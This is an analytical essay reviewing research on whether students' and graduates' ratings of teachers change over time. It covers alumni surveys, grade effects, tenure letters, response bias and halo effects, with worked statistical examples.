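The most direct evidence comes from *Do student evaluations match alumni expectations?*, which Carla Guevara and Scott Stewart published in *Managerial Finance* in 2011. It covers nine years of a specialised business master's programme at a large university in the north-eastern United States. Guevara and Stewart compared the usual end-of-course questionnaires with a survey at graduation and another of alumni. They used multiple regression to estimate how strongly each of three factors predicted satisfaction with a course when the other two stayed the same. The factors were how much people thought they had learned, how well the instructor had performed and how relevant the course was to their careers.

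Guevara and Stewart report that satisfaction at the end of a course depended most on the instructor's performance, and that career relevance had no statistically significant effect. Among alumni, career relevance mattered most, with 58% more influence than the instructor. Their findings appear in *Evaluating Student-Faculty Evaluations*, an article for the James G. Martin Center, a higher education think tank.

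The change had already appeared in the survey at graduation, so years of work experience cannot be the whole explanation. A further test suggested that students could tell during the programme which courses were relevant to their careers, but did not value that relevance until they had finished. If so, the graduates had changed their standards rather than learned anything new about the courses, perhaps because they were looking for jobs.

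Guevara and Stewart admitted that their data set was small. They also could not match each graduate's answers to the ones that person gave as a student, so some of the difference may come from comparing different people.

Their description of one result is also misleading. They wrote that there was "a 56 percent chance" that students considered career relevance completely unimportant. This figure is almost certainly a p-value of .56, which means that if relevance had no effect, chance would produce an apparent effect at least this large 56% of the time. A small study can easily get such a result even when the true effect is substantial.

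An effect that is significant among alumni but not among students also does not prove that the two groups differ. In an invented example, the estimated effect of relevance might be .15 among students, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of .26, and .50 among alumni, with a standard error of .20. The p-values would be about .56 and .01. But the difference between the two effects would be .35, with a standard error of .33, and chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

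Forgetting could also look like a change in values. A graduate may remember clearly that a course on bond pricing was useful at work, but only vaguely how well the instructor explained it. Vague memories make answers about the instructor noisier, and noise in the measurement of a factor usually shrinks its estimated influence. Instructors would then appear to matter less to alumni, even if alumni cared about good teaching as much as ever.

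### Asking people how much they have changed

Trainee teachers can apply their coursework within months. *Influence Factors of Lecture Evaluation Changes After Teaching Practice in Higher Education* (2025) describes a survey of Japanese students who took a course on teaching methods in 2019 and did their teaching practice in 2020. Eighteen volunteered and 17 gave valid answers. After the practice, they reported how much their evaluation of the course had changed and rated the course on nine aspects of the learning experience. Students who reported more change also tended to give higher ratings on five of the nine, including coherence and resonance. The researchers concluded that practical experience may change students' evaluations and recommended follow-up surveys.

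With only 17 people, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the survey could detect only fairly strong relationships. More importantly, the students gave both sets of answers on the same questionnaire, so the correlations might reflect their mood that day. A student who had just had a successful month in a classroom might have felt warmly about the course, and therefore both praised its coherence and reported having come to appreciate it more.

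Asking people how much their views have changed also invites them to report a change. They have to reconstruct what they thought a year earlier, and they may assume that teaching practice had taught them something about a course on teaching. Comparing their answers to the same form before and after the practice would avoid this problem.

Graduates in Iran gave a fuller account of how their criteria had changed. In *Viewpoint changes of medical sciences graduates in evaluating the performance of faculty members*, Azizi, Beheshid and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 graduates of Tabriz University of Medical Sciences who had worked for two to four years in nursing, medicine, laboratories and other jobs. Many said graduates think better of strict teachers who taught well, and worse of kind ones who did not. A dentist said easy-going teachers get lower marks from graduates. A radiology technician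 favoured teachers who had done practical work with students, and a nutrition expert said graduates give low ratings to eloquent speakers who taught badly. This fits the common expectation that people come to appreciate demanding teachers.

Their reasons varied. Some had found out at work which courses were useful. One appreciated a teacher more after becoming a parent. A laboratory scientist said that working alongside former teachers lowers graduates' opinion of them. That experience gives graduates new information about the teacher, but it may have little to do with the original lectures. Others thought the early ratings had been careless. An immunologist said that students do not fill in the forms properly because they never hear what happens as a result.

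However, several participants doubted that ratings change much. Another dentist saw no significant difference in graduates' answers, and a physiotherapist said that hardworking students keep their original scores. The laboratory scientist who thought less of teachers after working with them also said that graduates do not change their scores for a teacher's performance. Azizi and colleagues reconcile these statements by suggesting that graduates change their opinions of a teacher's ethics but not of the teaching, but that does not easily explain all the comments about strict teachers and practical skills.

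Azizi and colleagues chose interviewees partly for their experience of evaluating teachers and their willingness to talk about it, and did not compare the interviewees' old and new ratings. Most of the quoted remarks are about what "the graduates" think, so the dentist who said that graduates mark down easy-going teachers may have been describing a personal change of mind, a conversation with friends or a general belief about growing up. The interviews are a good source of ideas about what might change, but cannot show how often it does.

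### Before and after the exam

Over shorter periods, researchers have been able to compare actual ratings. The differences are mostly small and do not all go in the same direction. *A systematic review of factors influencing student ratings in undergraduate medical education course evaluations* (Schiekirka and Raupach, 2015) found only a few relevant studies in medical schools. In South Carolina, it made no difference whether students rated an anatomy course before or after the exam, though they had found that exam only moderately difficult. Among 304 students at the University of Pennsylvania, ratings rose as more weeks passed after a teaching event, but the average effect was only 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.06 points on a five-point scale if the standard deviation were one point.

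At another American medical school, ratings at the end of a course were lower than ratings during it. Scott, Hunt and Greig found a similar decline there over a year in which students gained clinical experience. The later decline is closer to a test of outcome information, because the students had begun to use what they learned in their earlier courses with patients. But it was a decline in the average rating, so the courses may still have ranked in the same order.

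A final exam gives students new information about a course, or at least about how well they understood it. At the Erasmus School of Economics in Rotterdam, students could fill in an online questionnaire at any time from a week before the final exam to a week after it. Arnold (2009), in *Do examinations influence student evaluations?*, analysed nearly 3,000 responses. Ratings given before and after the exam differed little among students who passed, but among those who failed, ratings given afterwards were significantly lower on a number of questions. Arnold thought that these students were protecting their self-esteem by blaming the course, and found no sign that they were taking revenge on the instructor. But students chose when to answer, and those who were already unhappy may have been more likely to wait.

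Even a real drop in the ratings that failing students give may barely affect a class average. If five students in a class of 25 fail and each lowers their rating by half a point, the average falls by only a tenth of a point. The average would fall further in a class where most students failed.

Exams and grades can also have opposite effects on ratings. Garrouste and Le Saout (2019), in *Can you buy pedagogy?*, used data from almost 100 courses over seven years at a French institution. Students gave lower ratings after the exam, but higher ones after they received their grades. Better grades went with slightly better ratings of the teacher's pedagogy. One explanation is that students leave an exam remembering the questions they could not answer, and feel relieved when the result is better than they feared. A university that moved its questionnaire from the week before the exam to the week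 after might therefore get lower ratings, and could undo some of the drop by waiting until students had their grades.

Feedback during the term matters too. In *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation*, Lin compared students who had taken midterm exams with students who had not. Both groups rated the professor before the final exam. Grades were significantly related to ratings only in the group with midterms, who had a clearer idea of how they were doing.

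More information does not always make ratings fairer. *Gender Bias and Temporal Effects in Standard Evaluations of Teaching* reports on introductory economics courses at several institutions, where students rated their instructors three times in one term. After instructors returned the first exam, ratings of female instructors fell relative to those of male instructors. Learning how they had done on the exam gave students no good reason to think worse of women's teaching than of men's.

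### The same students before and after their grades

Valen Johnson, a statistician then at Duke University, compared the same students' ratings before and after they knew their grades. His chapter *The DUET Experiment* describes a website on which Duke undergraduates rated their courses in 1998 and 1999. First-year students rated their autumn courses about ten weeks into the term and again about five months later, in spring. Each time they answered the same 38 questions, one of which asked what grade they expected or had received. Johnson could link their answers to their university records.

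This design let him separate the effect of grades from some other effects of time. Suppose two classmates both expect an A, but one gets a C. They have had the same teacher, winter break and months to reflect, so if students who get the C usually lower their ratings more, time alone cannot explain it. Comparing the early and late ratings is less useful for measuring the total effect of the delay, because the early rating came before the last weeks of teaching and the final exam.

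In ScienceBlog's *Adjusting GPAs*, Johnson said that expected and received grades had a very powerful effect on ratings. *A Review of Valen E. Johnson's Book* (McGehee, 2003) reports that a student's grade was about one-quarter to one-half as important as the class's average opinion in predicting how that student would rate a teacher. McGehee explains that a B tends to lower the ratings given by students who usually get As and raise the ratings given by those who usually get Cs.

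According to Esty (2004), who also reviewed the book, Johnson found little support for the idea that students reward lenient teachers with good ratings. He preferred the explanation that students take credit for their successes and blame other people for their failures. Arnold interpreted the ratings from students who failed in Rotterdam in a similar way.

Grades can strongly affect ratings even if ratings change little when grades arrive. A student who expects a C in November may give the teacher a low rating because of it, receive the C in December, and give the same low rating in April. The arrival of a grade should change a student's rating only if the grade is a surprise, and in a class average the pleasant surprises partly cancel the unpleasant ones.

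Only 29% of eligible Duke students took part in the experiment, and about half of those answered both surveys. Among first-year students, the participation rate was 35%. Johnson thought that students with little interest in their studies were under-represented and probably cared more about grades, in which case the true effect would be larger. But the website showed participants the average grades in past courses, which may have attracted the students who cared most about grades. Johnson had planned to run the experiment for three years, but Duke ended it after one, following protests from professors. One protest letter was written on behalf of five language and art departments and 28 individual professors, 21 of them mathematicians.

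### How values can change while the ranking stays the same

A simple calculation shows that Guevara and Stewart's result is compatible with the correlation of .83 that Overall and Marsh found between early and late class averages, although the two seem to conflict.

Suppose that people judge a course only by its instructor and its relevance, both measured on the same scale, in standard deviations above or below the average course. At the end of term, students give the instructor a weight of .7 and relevance a weight of .3. Years later, the weights are .4 and .6, so relevance has 50% more influence than the instructor, close to the 58% that Guevara and Stewart reported for alumni. Suppose also that the two qualities correlate .6 across courses, and that people's views of each course's instructor and relevance stay the same over time.

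The correlation between early and late ratings is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

- Variance of early ratings: .7² + .3² + 2(.7)(.3)(.6) = .832
- Variance of late ratings: .4² + .6² + 2(.4)(.6)(.6) = .808
- Covariance: (.7)(.4) + (.3)(.6) + .6 × [(.7)(.6) + (.3)(.4)] = .784
- Correlation: .784 / √(.832 × .808) = .96

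People gave more weight to the instructor at first and to relevance later, but they ranked the courses in almost the same order both times. The order hardly changed because they considered both qualities each time, and courses with good instructors also tend to be relevant. Even if people had judged entirely by the instructor at first and entirely by relevance later, the correlation between the two sets of ratings would be .6.

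The assumed correlation of .6 between the two qualities matters less than one might expect:

| Correlation between instructor and relevance | Correlation between early and late ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | .84 |
| .3 | .91 |
| .6 | .96 |
| .9 | .99 |

These figures leave out random error, which would lower the observed correlations. Under the assumptions about noise and personal opinions used earlier for Overall and Marsh's study, a shared view that correlated .96 with the old one would produce the observed .83 if nine or ten students rated each class. Their result is therefore compatible with no change in values or with a change about as large as the one Guevara and Stewart described.

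Even with a correlation of .96, some courses could move a long way in the rankings. If the two qualities follow a normal distribution, about 9% of all pairs of courses would swap places. The biggest gains would go to courses that were dull but useful. Take a statistics course whose instructor is one standard deviation below average, but whose relevance is one standard deviation above. Its early score is −.7 + .3, or −.4, and its late score is −.4 + .6, or +.2. Among 100 courses, it would rise from about 67th place to about 41st. Relevance would exceed instructor quality by at least two standard deviations in only about one course in 80, so such large moves have little effect on the overall correlation.

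## Can surveys of graduates measure the lasting value of a teacher?

Surveys of graduates can show which parts of a course people still use or remember, but they are much worse at showing how much one teacher contributed. If graduates care more than students do about whether a course was useful, as the business school's alumni seemed to, surveys need to ask about usefulness. Most existing surveys instead ask for a general opinion of the teacher or about the degree as a whole.

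### Letters in tenure files

Some American colleges ask former students about teachers who are up for tenure. Dartmouth College asked 80 of each candidate's past students, chosen at random, for evaluations, according to The Dartmouth's *When it comes to student input on tenure, no single formula* (2002). Centre College's *Procedures for Tenure* calls for confidential letters from 24 students and alumni, 16 drawn at random from class lists and eight taken from names the candidate submits. A committee at Lewis & Clark College (2023) recommended a similar sample of current and graduated students.

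Carleton College in Minnesota samples 150 of a teacher's current students and graduates, then adds 20 to 30 people the teacher chooses, according to its *Procedures for Gathering Student Evaluations* (2025). The college redraws the sample if, for example, students from large classes dominate it. Respondents explain how they judge teachers and describe this teacher's strengths and weaknesses. They also rate the teacher on a seven-point scale, from "among the least effective" to "among the most effective" of all the teachers they had at Carleton.

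The delay is often short. For a third-year review, Carleton sends the forms in the winter break and covers courses up to the previous spring, so respondents look back about six months to two years. For a tenure review, it sends them in summer and includes students who finished a course only weeks before. Each reply is labelled as coming from a current student or an alumnus, so Carleton could compare the two groups' opinions of every candidate. But the cover sheet summarises the scores by sex, major and whether the teacher chose the respondent, not by whether the respondent had graduated.

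Letters from people the candidate chose are nearly always positive. The provost of Macalester College told The Mac Weekly that such letters range from "good to great" and that problems usually appear in the anonymous surveys. Carleton separately reports the scores given by respondents the candidate chose. Dartmouth also marked which letters came from people the candidate chose, but Tom Cormen, a computer scientist there, said he gave them the same weight as letters from randomly chosen people.

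Former students may also be less candid if the teacher could identify them. Carleton College (2025) warns respondents that it cannot guarantee complete anonymity, because the teacher reads each form alongside a list of the courses the respondent took. A recent graduate who still needs a reference might prefer the arrangement at Amherst College (2022), where candidates see only a summary of the "retrospective letters" from students who did research with them.

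### Tom Deans's survey

Tom Deans, an English professor at the University of Connecticut, went through tenure twice. The first time was at a liberal arts college that contacted former students and did not allow end-of-term evaluation forms in the tenure file. The second was at a research university that relied almost entirely on the forms' summary scores. He missed the longer-term view of his teaching, so he emailed a six-question online survey to students from courses he had taught one and three years earlier. *Student evaluations — in the long run* (2010), a post on In Socrates' Wake, a blog about teaching philosophy, reports that 60% replied. The Duke Chronicle's *Rethink course evaluations, prof suggests* (2010) gives a slightly different account, in which the students had taken a class with him at Haverford College two years before.

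Deans wanted to know which readings students still remembered, whether drafting and revising had helped them write for other courses, and whether the community service in the course had influenced what they did later. The replies showed him clearly which readings and assignments had made an impression. A teacher can use that to decide what to keep, although an exercise students have forgotten may still have improved their writing.

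The survey could not show whether Deans taught better than his colleagues, because nobody had surveyed their students. He did not want the survey to replace end-of-term forms, which he called practical and valuable. He also told The Duke Chronicle that the students most affected by a course are the ones who respond, and that Haverford's students were unusually motivated.

The psychologist Howard Gardner ran a similar survey of people who had taken his Harvard course on ethics and excellence at work. His team emailed eight questions to 101 of them in 2013 and received 47 substantive replies. Mucinskas and Nichols report in *Do Students Really Remember What They Learn in School?* that 79% of the responses mentioned some influence on the person's work or private life. If that means 37 of the 47 people, the share among all 101 could be anywhere from 37%, if the course influenced none of the others,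 to 90%, if it influenced all of them. The survey also asked directly whether the course had changed how people approached situations, which makes it easy to think of an example. Mucinskas and Nichols acknowledge that memories may be wrong and that the people who benefited most may have been more likely to reply.

### Asking whether people used the material

Steven Garrett, a retired Pennsylvania State University professor, proposed a different kind of questionnaire in Physics Today in 2020. A few years after a course, the university would email former students five questions. Four are about use:

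- whether the material was useful in later courses
- whether they ever go back to their notes or textbook
- whether the solution to a problem from the course turned out to apply in their job
- whether they have used a technique from the course on a different problem

The fifth asks whether they would recommend taking the course with this professor or with someone else.

A rating of a teacher records an attitude, whereas Garrett's first four questions are mostly about whether something happened. An engineer who couldn't stand a lecturer may still use the lecturer's equations every week, and someone who adored an astronomy course may never have needed any of it. So although Overall and Marsh found a correlation of .83 between early and late ratings, we can't tell from it how many of those students used what they had learned.

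Whether graduates use what they were taught depends heavily on their jobs, though. Suppose two equally good teachers give the same physics course, and 80% of students who become engineers later use the material, compared with 20% of the rest. If three-quarters of one teacher's class and one-quarter of the other's become engineers, 65% of the first class will report using the material and 35% of the second. A university would have to compare teachers of the same course whose students went into similar work, which many small departments could not do.

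Garrett's fifth question does compare teachers, but most people take a course only once and don't know what the other instructor was like. Even the question about notes is ambiguous. Former students may go back to their notes because the notes are excellent, or because the lectures left them so confused that they have to relearn the subject.

### Would teachers teach differently?

Garrett expected his questionnaire to improve teaching as well as measure it. He argued that instructors would pay less attention to the classroom experience and more to its purpose if they knew that a university would judge them by what a course did for students' futures. He quoted the saying "You don't get what you expect, you get what you inspect." He had promoted the idea for at least 25 years without much success, and he cited no trial of it.

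Part of his argument has good support. At the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to classes at random, Carrell and West (2010) found that calculus students with highly rated instructors did better on the common exams but worse in later courses that required calculus, according to Wikipedia's *Course evaluation*. Ratings can therefore reward teaching that helps students now more than later, so there is a problem for a different incentive to correct. However, the academy is unusual. The Mathematical Association of America points out that students there arrive with a career path in mind and perhaps high motivation.

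Carrell and West's result does not show that teachers would change if a university judged them by how much students later used what they learned. To find out, a university could tell a random half of the instructors on a large shared course that former students' reports of such use would count in their next review, then compare how each group's students did in the following course. Comparing colleges that collect alumni letters with colleges that don't would be much less informative, because the two kinds of college attract different teachers and students, and because forms like Carleton's collect opinions rather than evidence of use.

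The incentive might also be weak, since a new instructor would wait years for the results. Garrett's saying also applies to his own proposal, since a university that inspects reports of use may get more reports of use. An instructor could give every technique a catchy name so that graduates recognise it when they use it. The instructor could also replace a difficult general idea with examples from the jobs most students are likely to take, which might make the course more useful at first but less useful after a change of career.

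### The Gallup-Purdue Index

The best-known survey linking professors to graduates' later lives is the Gallup-Purdue Index, which the polling company Gallup created with Purdue University. Gallup's *Great Jobs Great Lives* (2014) reports on web surveys of 29,560 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. Gallup asked whether they were engaged at work, meaning involved in and enthusiastic about their jobs, and whether they were thriving in five areas: purpose, social life, finances, community and health. It also asked how strongly they agreed with statements about their time at college.

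| Statement about college | Strongly agreed | Odds of being engaged at work | Odds of thriving in all five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one professor made me excited about learning | 63% | 2.0 times higher | 1.5 times higher |
| My professors cared about me as a person | 27% | 1.9 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
| A mentor encouraged my goals and dreams | 22% | 2.2 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
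| All three | 14% | 2.3 times higher | 1.9 times higher |

Comparing odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. Odds are the number of people who are engaged for each person who is not. Among employed graduates who reported all three kinds of support, 57% were engaged, compared with 39% of employed graduates overall. If 14% of employed graduates had all three, about 36% of the rest were engaged. The odds are then about 1.33 for graduates with all three and 0.56 for the rest. Their ratio is close to Gallup's 2.3, but graduates with all three were only about 1.6 times as likely to be engaged.

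The survey can't show that professors caused any of the gap between 57% and 36%, although the gap is still large and Gallup concluded that support and deep learning mean "everything" for graduates' long-term outcomes. People who enjoy their jobs may remember their professors more fondly as a result. Confident, sociable students may have an easier time finding mentors at college and settling in at work. Gallup measured the memories and the present feelings in the same survey, so it cannot separate these explanations from a real effect of teaching.

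The sample also leaves out people who started college and never finished. Kelchen (2014), in *Does College Improve Happiness?*, notes that only about 56% of first-time students complete a degree within six years. Including those who don't would let researchers compare similar people with different amounts of education. Kelchen adds that even this comparison would not establish causation.

Even a causal result would not help a tenure committee, because Gallup asked about "at least one professor" and "my professors" without asking for names. A graduate who had one exciting teacher would answer the first statement the same way as a graduate who had ten.

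### National surveys now

Britain's Graduate Outcomes survey contacts graduates about 15 months after they finish. It comes close to Garrett's approach by asking those in work how far they agree that they are "utilising what I learnt during my studies". A reader commenting on Wonkhe's *Graduate Outcomes gets tested* called the question leading and thought it made degrees look far more useful at work than they are. Graduates can count "everything you learnt on the degree", so almost anyone who writes emails at work could agree. The question also covers the whole degree, so it doesn't measure any one teacher's contribution.

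Between December 2024 and November 2025, the survey contacted 1,002,175 graduates. In HESA's *Results*, 85% of UK graduates agreed that what they were doing was meaningful, and 76% felt it fitted their plans. These answers describe graduates' lives, which a good lecturer may have influenced a lot or not at all.

Australia surveys people when they finish their degree and again three years later, so researchers can follow the same graduates. Future Campus' *20% Of Grads Feel Overqualified* reports that more than 48,000 people from 127 institutions took part in the round that ended in 2025. Such a survey could avoid one of Gallup's problems by asking graduates about their professors when they finish, before they know how their careers will turn out, and about their work three years later.

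### Who replies

Michael Scriven objected that very few graduates answer surveys, but response rates vary a great deal. Carleton College's *2009 Alumni Survey* (2010) reached 22,808 former students, and 8,248 replied. In Britain, Ipsos' *2026 National Student Survey Results* (2026) give the response rate for students still in their final year.

| Survey | Who was asked | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
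| National Student Survey, 2026 | Final-year students | 72% |
| Tom Deans | His students from one and three years earlier | 60% |
| Howard Gardner, 2013 | Some of his former students | 47% |
| Carleton alumni, 2009 | Former students from all decades | 36% |
| Graduate Outcomes, 2024–25 | Graduates after about 15 months | 35% |

The response rate for the British graduate survey fell from 35% to 32% in a year, according to Wonkhe, a higher education news site. Wonkhe adds that research by HESA, the statistics agency, found that response bias did not undermine careful use of the results. At Carleton, 51% of former students from the 2000s replied, but only 23% of those from the 1950s did. The rate was 10% among people who had left without graduating.

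Fewer replies lower reliability only moderately. In a class of 25, a response rate of 72% gives 18 ratings, and 35% gives about nine. Using Marsh's estimate of .23 for the correlation between two classmates' ratings, the reliability of the class average falls from .84 to .73. A university can recover the loss by combining ratings from several classes.

Nonresponse bias is harder to correct. Suppose that 40 of a teacher's 100 former students found the course useful. If 60% of them reply, but only 20% of the others do, the university receives 24 favourable answers and 12 unfavourable ones. The overall response rate is 36%, the same as Carleton's, and two-thirds of the replies are favourable although only 40% of the class found the course useful. Surveying more classes would not remove this bias, but would make the result look more certain. If every teacher's replies had a similar bias, the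 teachers might still rank in the right order, but a teacher who inspires strong loyalty in a few students would probably gain more than one who is useful to many but inspires less loyalty.

Ending reminders early could add to the problem. St. Olaf College invites 70 current students and recent alumni to review a tenure candidate, and sends reminders until at least 35 have replied or September ends (*Student Reviews of Teaching and Advising*, 2023). People who need a third reminder may have had a different experience of the teacher from those who answer the first email.

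Erica De Bruin, Ann Owen and Stephen Wu of Hamilton College tested a shorter delay in a randomised experiment. Student Voice AI's *Who responds to student evaluations?* (2026) reports that the experiment covered 210 courses taught in 2022–23 by 40 tenured teachers who volunteered. Some students answered at the end of the semester and others at the start of the next. Hamilton College (2025) reports that waiting reduced the response rate, especially among final-year students. The rate fell less among Black, Hispanic and multiracial students than among white students, so respondents were more representative of the student body by race. However, students who ignored the end-of-semester form had to wait two extra weeks for their grades, while the delayed group faced no such penalty, which may explain some of the drop.

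### Crediting one teacher among forty

Graduates also have to remember who taught them what. Carleton's online form helps by listing the courses each person took with the teacher. Gallup gave no such help, and some of its respondents had graduated in the 1950s or earlier. Carson Grill, a business student at the University of North Carolina, told The Daily Tar Heel that it was best to fill in the form immediately, while everything was still fresh. Douglas MacLean, a philosopher there, suggested keeping the current forms and inviting students to evaluate the course again a year or so later. That would record the details before students forgot them and let researchers see who had changed their mind.

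Even graduates who remembered their teachers perfectly would find it hard to tell how much each one contributed to their later success. An American bachelor's degree typically involves about 40 courses. Suppose that each has a different teacher, that the teachers' effects on a graduate's later success are equally variable and independent, and that nothing else affects success. The standard deviation of the teachers' combined effect is then √40, or about 6.3, times that of one teacher's effect. Having one teacher who is a standard deviation better than average would therefore improve a graduate's success by only about 0.16 standard deviations (1/6.3).

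A researcher would need answers from about 630 of the teacher's former students and 630 similar people who had an average teacher to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. At a response rate of 35%, the researcher would have to contact about 1,800 people in each group. In reality, family, health, luck and the economy also matter, so the numbers would have to be larger. General questions about careers and well-being are therefore almost useless for judging an individual teacher.

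With Garrett's questions, graduates trace the benefit themselves, so this calculation isn't needed. That works best for something distinctive, such as a method of measuring vibrations that only one course covered. It works poorly for clear writing or careful argument, because a student may have practised these with a dozen teachers and may later credit the most memorable one.

### When the answers arrive

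Garrett thought universities had time to wait, because many of a teacher's students will have graduated by the time the teacher comes up for tenure in the seventh year. But few will have been working for long. Suppose a university surveys graduates in the summer after a teacher's sixth year. Assuming a four-year degree, students who took a first-year course in the teacher's first year will have graduated only two years earlier. Only students who took the teacher's courses later in their degrees could have been out for three years or more, and all of them will have met the teacher in the teacher's first three years.

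The most experienced graduates would be judging the teacher's earliest work. The Brown economist Andrew Foster said that instructors are still learning the job in those years. The teacher may since have replaced the textbook, the assignments and half of the lectures, so the graduates' answers could show that the old course was useful without showing whether the new one is.

A university could use graduates' later answers when it decides whether to promote a professor to full professor. That decision usually comes several years after tenure, when many more graduates have had time to use what they learned. Instructors on short contracts have no such later review. Garrett made a similar suggestion about sabbaticals, that professors applying for their next one be asked what came of the last.

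## Why did delay change ratings so little?

A university that waits three years to ask graduates about a teacher will mostly get the opinions it could have collected in the last week of term. Students may have seen everything they needed by then, or graduates may be repeating an old verdict. They may answer every question according to how much they liked the teacher. They may never find out how well the teaching served them. Or many of them may change their minds in opposite directions, so the averages stay the same. These explanations could all be partly true, but they have different practical consequences. For example, giving graduates information about their teachers' results would achieve little if they already knew all they needed to answer the questions.

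### Questions students could already answer

*The DUET Experiment* lists the 38 questions that Valen Johnson put to students at Duke, including how organised the instructor was, how easy it was to meet the instructor outside class and how severe the grading was. Students near the end of a course have had months of evidence on these points, and they get no more once the course is over. None of the questions asks whether the material was useful after the course.

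A few of the questions are hard to answer at the time. One is how well the instructor related the material to current research, which a student who goes on to a doctorate could judge better later. Another is how the instructor compares with all the others the student has had at Duke, who number only a handful for a first-year student in the autumn but dozens for a graduate.

If ratings change little because students can already see what they are rating when they take the course, their answers about clear explanations and fair grading should change less over the years than their answers about the value of the course. Marsh's questionnaire has both kinds of question, so researchers who can match each person's early and late forms could test this.

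Some evidence suggests that students notice particular things about a teacher. Marsh and Hocevar examined 314 instructors who each taught the same course at least four times in four years, to different students each time. An instructor whom one class rated as enthusiastic but poorly organised tended to get similar ratings from the others. If students had rated instructors only on how much they liked them, the classes would have had little reason to agree on such a pattern.

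Sangwa and Nsabiyumva (2025), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning*, object that students cannot judge how complete a curriculum is, or how well it fits an industry, until they apply what they learned. That is plausible, but forms like Duke's have no questions about either, so stable ratings neither support nor refute it. Sangwa and Nsabiyumva also write that alumni reverse many of their student ratings, preferring exacting teachers to entertaining ones. They cite the Gallup-Purdue Index, among other sources, but graduates in that survey never rated a named teacher. Widespread reversals would also be hard to reconcile with Feldman's average correlation of .69 between graduates' and current students' ratings.

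### Repeating an old verdict

Psychologists distinguish two ways of forming an opinion. In an on-line judgement (the term is unrelated to the internet), people form an opinion as information comes in and adjust it as they go. In a memory-based judgement, they form an opinion only when later asked for one, using whatever they can remember.

Hastie and Park (1986) set out this distinction in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*. When people judge from memory, their opinions match what they recall, so someone who remembers mostly good things gives a good verdict. Opinions formed on-line usually don't match what people recall, because people retrieve their earlier verdict and may have forgotten the details behind it. A student who found a teacher clear in week three and still clear in week eight can keep that opinion after forgetting both lectures.

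If graduates were repeating an opinion they formed in the classroom, that would answer the worry that they remember too little to rate anybody. But their ratings would also be less valuable, because they wouldn't reflect anything the graduates had learned since.

Even a vivid memory of a teacher may not show that a graduate has reconsidered their opinion. In some of the models that Hastie and Park describe, the opinion shapes the memory. A graduate who liked a teacher may recall the good classes more easily, or may have taken in more of them at the time. An admirer may also remember one terrible class because it was so unexpected. An example that a graduate gives to support a rating may therefore be a result of the opinion rather than its cause.

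Students probably judge their teachers on-line. Most know that they will be asked to fill in a form, and it also seems to matter that a teacher is an individual rather than a group. McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) had people read statements about the behaviour of individuals or groups. When the instructions did not push them towards either on-line or memory-based judgement, they made more on-line judgements about individuals than about groups.

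However, the usual way of testing memory may make opinions seem more independent of memory than they are. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, argues that asking people to recall the original facts is a poor way to find out what was in their minds when they judged. In a direct comparison, a measure that people generated themselves showed a link between memory and judgement, while the usual recall measure did not. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* also reports that researchers need more comprehensive memory measures to detect the link. Findings about opinions formed in an experiment also may not apply to opinions of a teacher several years later.

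A student who takes 40 courses and answers 20 questions on each form gives about 800 ratings, so graduates can hardly be remembering the ratings themselves. If they are repeating anything, it must be the opinion of the teacher that led to those ratings.

Filling in a form might itself fix an opinion, because it makes the student settle on one. To test this, a university could divide each class at random into three groups:

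- The first group rates the teacher only at the end of term, as a yardstick.
- The second rates the teacher at the end of term and again three years later.
- The third rates the teacher only three years later.

If filling in the form fixes students' opinions, the second group's late ratings should match other students' early ratings better than the third group's do. The early ratings have to come from other students because people's late ratings will match their own early ones better than a classmate's, whether or not the form fixes opinions.

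### Predicting ratings from half a minute of video

If graduates are repeating an old opinion, they may have formed it early in the course. Strangers can predict students' ratings from less than a minute of teaching. In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) used videos of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduates at a private university. They took three ten-second clips from one of each teacher's classes and removed the sound. Nine undergraduates rated the clips on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and enthusiasm. Their combined ratings correlated .76 with the end-of-semester ratings from the teachers' own students.

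With three two-second clips of each teacher, the correlation was .71, but with five-second clips it was .44. More footage should not make the predictions worse, so the drop is probably due to chance in a sample of 13 teachers. The 95% confidence interval for the .76 correlation is about .36 to .92. Staff at the university's teaching centre had picked teachers with a fairly wide range of ratings, which tends to raise a correlation.

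The combined ratings of the nine judges, all strangers, correlated .76 with the students' ratings. A single judge's ratings would have correlated only about .5 (.76 × √(.36/.85)), because their reliability was .36, compared with .85 for the nine combined.

The basic result does not depend on those 13 teachers, though. For *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal filmed professors in 67 courses and found that nine-second clips could predict end-of-course ratings.

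The strangers saw a small sample of the behaviour that the students saw all term. If a teacher is lively in every class, a clip and a whole semester can lead to the same opinion, however carefully the students think about it. The result therefore doesn't show that students make up their minds in half a minute and ignore the rest of the course. Allowing for the teachers' physical attractiveness reduced the correlation only from .76 to .74, so good looks explained little of the result.

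Ambady and Rosenthal did not follow the students after the course. Ratings would be stable for years if graduates mainly remembered a teacher's manner, but also if they remembered clear explanations. Confident, enthusiastic teachers may explain things more clearly.

### A general liking for the teacher

A halo effect occurs when people's general opinion of someone changes how they rate that person's particular qualities. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who had a European accent. The instructor was warm in one interview and cold in the other. People who saw the warm interview found the instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating.

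Ratings on teaching forms are also subject to a halo effect. *Investigating Halo and Ceiling Effects in Student Evaluations of Instruction* describes an experiment in which 537 students at three universities rated a recorded lecture. The researchers varied whether specific teaching behaviours were good or bad, and found a robust halo effect even though they had designed features of the form to prevent it.

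Halo is harder to measure in real courses, because a well-organised teacher may actually be fairer too. Cannon and Cipriani (2021), in *Quantifying halo effects in students' evaluation of teaching*, avoided this problem by using a question about whether the lecture room was big enough. They compared the answers with the room's actual size, which does not depend on how good the lecturer is. Michela, in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching*, reanalysed their findings and concluded that there was more halo and less validity than they had reported. Cannon and Cipriani (2024) published a reply, so the size of the effect remains in dispute.

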